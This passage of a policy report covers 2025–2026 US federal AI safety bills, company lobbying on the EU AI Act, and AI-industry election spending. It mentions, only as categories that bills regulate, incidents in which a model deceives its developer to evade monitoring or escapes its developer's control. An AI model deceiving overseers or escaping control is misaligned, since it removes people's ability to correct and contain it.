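A draft executive order leaked the same month. It dismissed SB 53 as a response to a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, according to *Here’s the draft Trump executive order on AI*. It also blamed state laws on proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". David Sacks made the same accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. The draft would have had Sacks and the Federal Communications Commission chairman start a process to consider a federal disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state laws.

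Trump signed the final order in December. It set the goal of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president can't repeal state laws, but he can tell federal lawyers to challenge them in court, attach conditions to some federal money and ask Congress to act. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free enterprise, concluded six months later that preemption would still require a compromise between the parties, even with all three federal branches involved. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has that many.

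The industry's involvement in the order is harder to document than its requests for preemption. Neither TechNet's November poll nor the executives' meeting with Trump the day before he signed shows a company's position on the order. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 only months before, so an order attacking such laws contradicted its stated view.

### The Great American AI Act

By the summer of 2026 the administration had more reason to want federal safety rules. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. After months of dismissing national security risks from AI, prominent Trump officials changed their tone, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

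The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, offered audits twice a year in exchange for a three-year freeze on state rules for developing AI, a trade that had been missing in 2025. It would also give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

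The draft's safety rules resembled the state laws but differed in detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft exempted developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws apply some duties to frontier developers of any size. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk was broader, including risks of deaths or damage from more than one incident. Its reporting rules were also broader in covering some events that had not yet hurt anyone, but they left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which the state laws include.

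DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the preemption clause could override three state laws on frontier developers. The clause reserved the regulation of AI development for the federal government but let states regulate AI use. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where the line between the two falls. For example, a state might forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm, which appears to regulate use, but a company that can comply only by retraining its model could argue that the rule regulates development.

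Few people outside the industry liked the trade. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it worse than no law.

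ITI, the trade association whose nonprofit had paid for the Austin trip, welcomed the draft. OpenAI had published its own blueprint two days earlier. It would require frontier models to pass a CAISI review supported by private assessors, and would make companies liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. These duties appear substantial, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the review would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment, and that the blueprint covers liability in a single general principle. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Anthropic was meanwhile promoting its own framework to Congress.

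### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier safety part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is quick for Congress.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption would be much narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, the bill would override state rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment. Outside evaluators would have to meet federal standards and hold a licence.

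Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, supported the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued in an endorsement collected by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with AI better than fixed rules, as long as the verifiers were accountable for real-world outcomes. A dispute about Anthropic soon centred on that condition.

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

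### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. The 37-page draft does not name Anthropic, and Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, could not confirm who wrote it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, removed that doubt by publicly defending the text. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

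The draft was unfinished, with blank penalties and an empty section for findings, but its main process was clear. Rijo and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe how it would work:

1. The largest developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days.
2. Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, assess their models every 180 days. The developer may pay the evaluator if the fee does not depend on the result.
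3. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk tells Commerce within 72 hours.
4. If Commerce wants to block the model, it asks a federal court in Washington. It has to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
5. The court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

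The draft would also override state laws on safety disclosures, incident reports and outside evaluation. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and business use of AI.

Anthropic's draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while the Act's threshold is ten times higher (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Hashim (2026) severely criticizes the draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, but credits it with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

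Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act also defined a large developer differently. The draft set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, as California does. The FRONTIER Act based its test on how much a company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over three years. A spending test also covers laboratories that do not yet have much revenue, which New York's final law exempts.

### The objections to Anthropic's draft

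Hashim's first objection is that evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence or federal standards to meet. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on fees tied to results would not prevent this, because every evaluator would know that a developer could pay a strict evaluator in full and then hire a more lenient one for the next assessment.

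The second objection concerns the court. Judges would decide each question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so the testers' opinion of the model would carry no special weight. Judges would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it did not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

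Calvin's point is a little overstated, because Commerce would have to prove the danger before the court could block anything. But judges deciding whether to grant an injunction normally weigh the harm on both sides, and a law that lists the harm on only one side encourages them to favour that side. The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July, Commerce might have to show that something far worse was about to happen.

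The $1 billion and 50-person thresholds in Anthropic's draft also drew a lot of criticism, but its rival, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), defines catastrophic risk with the same figures. The act requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" rather than imminent.

Hashim found that both texts would preempt state frontier laws like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model. The draft also has a serious defect, given that Anthropic expects AI to improve very quickly. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules as AI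 improved.

### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices working on AI had wanted to see Anthropic's policy framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see become law. For example, Cimino said, the team did not know how to write Amodei's ideas on pacing into legislation because they were too new.

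He then answered the criticisms one by one:

- **Preemption.** Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that the override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He compared this with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The company would revise the wording to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left every regulator unconstrained.
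- **Blocking a model.** The power to stop a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful test. But the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power, and Anthropic was willing to discuss it.
- **Thresholds.** Anthropic had taken them from California law. It was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino's standard for preemption is reasonable, but the draft did not meet it. The draft would have replaced three state laws with a federal system that used unlicensed evaluators, could not update its standards and made it difficult to stop a dangerous model. Congress already had a safer option in the FRONTIER Act, which would override largely the same laws.

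His defence of the court test is stronger. The administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and an appeals court had upheld the company's supply-chain designation four days before the draft's last edit on September 29. Any company treated that way might want a judge to check the government's actions against it. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

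Cimino compared the court process with emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He would let officials stop a dangerous model immediately and give the developer a quick hearing afterwards. That would protect the developer from a long, baseless suspension, though not from losing some business in the meantime. The approach suits cases where the harm may be irreversible.

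Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, but Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both statements can be true only if the ban had exceptions for those powers. An export control can remove a model from use as effectively as a suspension, and Anthropic had already experienced this.

On December 7, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also acknowledged mistakes in the process. His explanation makes it less likely that he deliberately reversed his position, but Anthropic's lobbyists had asked lawmakers to consider the text, and the company's spokesperson had defended it.

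### Three bills that keep state laws

By early December, Congress had three new proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, after publishing an outline on November 19. The SAFE AI Act was the only bipartisan one of the three, as Maloy is a Republican.

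*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table lists them alongside the draft Anthropic circulated.

| Clause | Anthropic's draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
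| Who evaluates models | Registered evaluators without a licence | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standard | Commerce cannot set one | No binding federal standard | Approval before release | Binding government standards |
| Blocking a model | A court, if Commerce proves its case | The government | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
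| Stronger state laws | Overrides those on disclosure, incidents and evaluation | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | None | CAISI may impose them |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally as well as before release. The earlier test matters because a developer may use a dangerous model in its own research long before selling it. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. These powers could, in effect, let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

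The SAFE draft's greatest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If AI advances as fast as its developers expect, evaluators would start work several generations of models too late. The MONITOR Act would make approval a legal requirement, formalising what the administration already does with less predictable tools such as export controls. The revised FRONTIER Act would require the least of companies.

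All three proposals abandon preemption of stronger state laws, the subject of nearly all federal debate in 2025. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act presented this as a strength. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

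The change may also lose votes. In July, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act presented uniform national standards as one of its main benefits (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte about the new version. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has opposed new legal duties for AI companies. Preemption is the most obvious concession they could offer in exchange.

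### Where the companies stand on the three bills

In their December 4 comparison, Hashim and colleagues report no position by OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft on the bills. The texts of the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals had appeared only that week, so the companies had barely had time to read them. Each company's past requests give some idea of which clauses it might oppose, though it may still support a bill despite disliking one of its clauses.

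OpenAI's past positions partly support and partly conflict with the proposed federal laws. The MONITOR Act resembles both the licence that Altman requested in 2023 and the prior approval that he called "disastrous" in 2025. In its June blueprint, OpenAI accepted a CAISI gate and liability for severe harms, so opposing those ideas in the SAFE AI Act on principle would be awkward. It could still object to the details, especially the use of government evaluators instead of the private assessors it had proposed. Altman and Brockman also wanted AI labs to agree on capability limits among themselves, while the draft SAFE AI Act would let a regulator decide.

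None of the three bills would give Google and Meta the preemption they asked for in 2025. Both companies' chief executives signed the September accord, which said it might make sense to turn its audits into law. That position is consistent with either supporting the revised FRONTIER Act or asking for a weaker bill that overrides state laws. Microsoft did not sign the accord. In its 2025 comment to the White House, it favoured a voluntary risk framework, which is far less strict than requiring government approval for every advanced model.

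Anthropic's public proposals are closest to the SAFE AI Act. In November Amodei asked for legislation with embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI development, and the SAFE draft contains both. The SAFE draft also leaves stronger state laws in force and lets the Commerce Secretary block a model without first getting a court's approval. Anthropic's own draft had been most protective of developers on those two points.

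## Company positions on European AI law

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, the kind of comprehensive law that Congress was still debating at the end of 2026. Companies argued over which companies should have duties under the Act and, after it passed, over when those duties should start. Their main complaint about American state laws, that each state writes its own, did not apply because the Act covers all 27 member countries.

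### What the Act requires

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before they sell it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. Their developers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's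 threshold.

### What organisations told the Commission in 2020

Between February and June 2020, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asked for comments on its options for regulating AI and received 1,216 responses. Three political scientists later analysed 505 of them, excluding those from private citizens, anonymous respondents and organisations with no office in the EU. Companies and business associations sent about 40 percent of the 505. The rest came from universities, campaign groups, trade unions, public authorities and others.

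Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and safety risks, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They rated six possible legal requirements on the same scale, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. The researchers averaged each set of answers to give each organisation one score for concern and another for how strict it wanted the law to be. The table shows the average scores their statistical model predicts for each group.

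| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted looser rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies and other businesses wanted similarly strict rules, with scores of 4.06 and 4.22 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

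The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which the researchers measured with an index of start-ups, investment and similar indicators. The model predicts a strictness score of about 4.4 for a business in a country at the bottom of the index and about 4.1 for one at the top. Companies with more AI to sell may have more to lose from regulation, though a comparison of countries at one point in time can't rule out other causes.

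The high scores are weak evidence that business wanted a strict law. A company loses nothing by agreeing that human oversight is important, and the questions did not specify who would have to provide it. In its written comments, the CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so few respondents would have had general-purpose models in mind.

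### Who should answer for a general-purpose model

The Commission's first draft, published in 2021, classified AI systems by their intended use, which left it unclear how to treat a model with thousands of uses. In 2022 lawmakers considered amendments that would have brought such models under the high-risk rules.

The largest developers objected. Google told European commissioners that summer that classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk could harm consumers and hold back innovation, TIME reported. TIME based its report on documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. Microsoft co-signed an industry letter arguing that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI, because a developer could not predict everything customers would build with its software. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever used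 a model for a high-risk purpose.

The companies are right that a developer can't foresee every use of its model, but a hospital that uses it to rank patients can't inspect the model's training data or retrain the model if it turns out to be biased. A law that put every duty on the hospital would require it to provide information that only the developer has.

### OpenAI's white paper and the final Act

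OpenAI made a similar case in private. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and that September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company also described its safety measures at length.

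Perrigo compared OpenAI's requests with the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. Parliament then had to negotiate the text with the Council, which represents national governments, so the table uses the Act as it became law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with later changes marked.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act |
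|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Granted, but their developers have separate duties |
| Drop a proposal to make AI high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work | Granted; companies must label some AI content instead |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Largely granted through an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions |
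| Allow quick safety updates without a new official assessment | Partly granted; a high-risk system needs a new assessment only after a substantial change |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". That is fair about which systems count as high-risk, but it leaves out the separate duties for general-purpose models, which became stricter during the final negotiations and apply most heavily to developers like OpenAI. The company told Perrigo that it had supported a separate category for these models. Google and Microsoft were lobbying for much the same classification, so the white paper can't show how much difference OpenAI made.

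The white paper is often contrasted with Altman's request to the Senate, eight months later, to create a licence for powerful models. The two are not strictly inconsistent, since GPT-3 was much less capable than the models he wanted to license, and OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT. In London in the same month as his testimony, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then the most advanced AI bill, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. That threat is harder to reconcile with his request for new regulation in America. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let lawmakers make them a legal minimum.

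### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

European companies also lobbied. After Parliament approved its version of the law in June 2023, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for looser rules. The most effective pressure came that autumn from two politically connected start-ups. Mistral, founded in Paris a few months earlier, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, were the best hopes of France and Germany for a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

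By November, negotiators were close to agreeing on binding duties for the most powerful models, but France, Germany and Italy then objected to any such duties. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, under which developers would follow codes of conduct and face no penalties at first. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, denied that his company was trying to block the Act. He argued publicly that the Act should regulate products built with AI, not the underlying models, as Google and Microsoft had the year before.

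The three governments lost on the main point, because the December 2023 deal made the duties binding and set fines for breaking them. But it reserved the strictest duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that Mistral and Aleph Alpha were not thought to have reached. It also excused developers of less powerful open models from most of the paperwork. Mistral, which released its models openly, benefited from both provisions.

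It is unclear how much of this the start-ups caused. France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own and already knew that rules could burden young firms. The start-ups also made much of their case in Paris and Berlin, where the EU's register of lobbyists does not apply, so there is no full public record of what they asked for. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament complained that they had softened the law to protect a European champion and then learned that it was working with a large American company. The partnership weakened the argument that lighter rules would make Europe independent, though it does not show that Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf.

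### The code of practice

The Act sets out in broad terms the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice explaining how to meet these duties, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all these developers, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced models.

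Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Most of the large developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first to sign. Anthropic also signed. Google signed with reservations, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law or exposed trade secrets. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu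 and DeepSeek did not sign, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its choice fits Musk's lukewarm support for California's SB 1047, which also dealt with catastrophic risks. It is convenient as well, because a company that trains models on vast amounts of online text has much to lose from copyright rules. xAI still has to obey the Act on transparency and copyright, and must show the Commission how it does so.

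Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

The second reason has some merit, since the code is much more specific than the law, for example about when a developer should bring in outside evaluators. But a voluntary code can't extend the law for a company that doesn't sign it. The first reason is weaker, because signing was meant to reduce uncertainty. By refusing, Meta gave up an agreed way of complying and had to persuade regulators that its own way was good enough. It may have judged that its open models fitted the code badly, or that a public refusal would help its campaign against the Act. Kaplan had said in February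 that Meta would ask President Trump for help whenever it felt that European rules discriminated against it. The American government later accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Signing the code is weak evidence that a company supported the Act. The duties that the code explains took effect on August 2, 2025 whether or not a company signed, and the code was probably the easiest way to meet them. Mistral signed within weeks of asking the Commission to suspend those duties. OpenAI also tried to use its signature in California, where it asked the governor to count the code as compliance with state law.

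### The campaign for a delay

In an open letter of July 2025, Mistral and more than 40 other European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the EU AI Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The signatories included Airbus and ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture advanced chips. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

The campaign had begun earlier. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, named the AI Act and data protection law among the rules holding back Europe's economy. Less than two weeks later, Meta organised an open letter called "EU needs AI". At least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had close partnerships with it, although the letter appeared to come from European business, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate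 Lobby League* (2026). LobbyControl is a German group that campaigns for tighter limits on lobbying, often with Corporate Europe Observatory.

The Commission changed its mind about a delay within months. On November 19, 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the part that amends the AI Act, would tie the start of the high-risk rules to the completion of technical standards, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law made the Commission's deadlines the fixed start dates. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

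### What companies asked for and what they got

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with the industry's lobbying papers. The two groups published it in January, so it does not cover the final law. The last column of the table comes from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* and the law itself.

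| Request | Who made it | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | Rejected; duties for general-purpose models did not change |
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards are ready | DigitalEurope; the CCIA asked for a similar delay to the Act in general | December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, whether or not standards are ready |
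| Stop making companies register systems that they judge exempt from the high-risk rules | Dot Europe; DigitalEurope wanted to end all registration | Rejected, but registration is simpler |
| Let developers of any AI system use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | Google and ITI | Granted, but only where strictly necessary |

The industry got its delay of 16 months for the first group of systems and 12 months for the second. The delay will last much longer for some products, because a company that launches a system before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties unless it significantly changes the design. For example, an employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never had to comply because its developer launched it in November 2027.

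The amendment gave companies nothing new on general-purpose models. The Commission could enforce those rules from August 2, 2026, as planned, and its AI Office gained more authority over products that developers build on their own models. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which nobody had requested in the lobbying papers. Meta was disappointed even by the more generous proposal. In a paper for the Irish government, which was about to chair the Council's meetings, it wrote that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of Europe's digital rules.

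The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives a good reason for the delay, which is that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready to check compliance. Without standards, a careful company would have had to guess what regulators would accept. Member countries had raised the same problem, so some delay was likely even if Meta and DigitalEurope had stayed silent. But late standards don't justify the Commission's proposal to let companies stop registering systems they had themselves exempted. This was the least defensible of its proposals and the one lawmakers rejected.

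In The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), two campaign groups compared eight changes with industry positions and found that seven closely matched. Only three of the eight concerned the AI Act. The other five concerned privacy law, including one that would make it easier to train AI on personal data without asking for consent. The groups chose which changes to examine, and a match does not prove industry influence, since an official could have reached the same conclusion as DigitalEurope after reading about the missing standards in the newspaper. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited replies to the analysis on its *EU* page. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond, and the CCIA declined to comment.

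The Commission's consultation is better evidence of unequal access. While preparing the omnibus, the Commission held five workshops, which it called "reality checks". LobbyControl counted 138 participants, of whom 114 represented companies and nine represented civil society. Companies know whether they can follow a rule, but people wrongly rejected by a hiring system also know something about how the rules work in practice.

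The amendment benefited machinery makers as well as technology companies. It took most AI in machinery out of the Act's high-risk rules and left it to the EU's machinery law. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose country has a large machinery industry. If that is correct, it repeats the pattern of 2023, when a national government carried an industry's request into the negotiations.

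### What technology companies spend in Brussels

The digital industry declared spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated these totals from the EU Transparency Register. The ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total, according to Euronews (2025).

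LobbyControl's newest figures, from May 2026, count only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million. The 23 in the technology sector declared €73 million, 58 percent more than in 2020 and more than finance, energy or chemicals. This lower total leaves out hundreds of smaller budgets, so it does not show that spending has fallen since 2025. Meta declared the most, at more than €10 million, followed by Amazon with €9 million, Apple with €8 million and Microsoft with €7 million. Google declared about €4.5 million, according to *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026). Meta's total for the year is only about twice what it spent on US federal lobbying in a single quarter.

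AI was the most common subject of the industry's lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), a summary of the campaigners' findings. But like federal filings in the United States, the spending totals don't show how much of the money went on AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear among the biggest spenders, but they and Nvidia were among the American companies that had the most meetings with the Commission between 2025 and September 2026, according to an analysis by the Dutch outlet Emerce that Kitson cites. American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each and European ones 2.4, though the gap narrowed when Emerce left out American groups with a registered address in Europe, such as Google and Meta.

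Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl want binding disclosure rules and a "firewall" between officials and technology lobbyists, and they choose figures that support that case. In January, for instance, they reported that Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous five years. Part of that increase comes from better records, because Parliament had only recently begun to require all members to publish their meetings. Far-right parties also won more seats in 2024. The spending totals are more reliable because anyone can check them against the register, though the register contains errors. LobbyControl found at least 16 organisations whose declared budgets looked implausibly high, and it suspects some of the larger lobby groups declare too little.

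## Company money in elections

Super PACs focused on AI spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), which draws on federal election filings. That is about ten times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter. Most of the candidates that AI groups backed in close November races lost, but a super PAC can also influence lawmakers it never runs advertisements against.

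### How the threat works

Suppose 100 members of Congress are deciding whether to sponsor a strict AI bill, and a super PAC can afford to attack five of the sponsors. An attack raises a member's chance of losing by ten percentage points. If all 100 sponsor the bill, each faces an average extra risk of half a point. If only ten do, the super PAC can attack half of them, and the average extra risk rises to five points. Each member who drops out therefore makes sponsorship riskier for the rest. If they all drop out, the super PAC gets what it wanted without spending anything, so its influence doesn't appear in its filings.

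A super PAC's threat to spend against lawmakers works only if they believe it, so the group needs a large bank balance and a few conspicuous defeats of candidates it opposed. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, had both in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules while giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Crypto groups put $40.1 million into the Ohio Senate race, in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. They also spent about $10 million each to help two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win their Senate races.

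Fairshake said that Brown would leave the Senate "thanks to our efforts". Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, had boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

Fear of Fairshake may have helped the crypto industry in 2025, when Congress passed the Genius Act, a law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). But it wasn't enough to pass the industry's larger goal, the Clarity Act, which would have covered the whole crypto market. That bill failed in the Senate in the autumn of 2026, when a procedural vote fell far short of the 60 votes it needed (White, 2026, *Issue 110*).

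AI investors copied Fairshake's methods and also drew on its people. Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run the largest AI network, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*.

### The networks and their donors

That network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It has a Democratic arm called Think Big, a Republican arm called American Mission, and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which ran a $10 million advertising campaign for the national rulebook.

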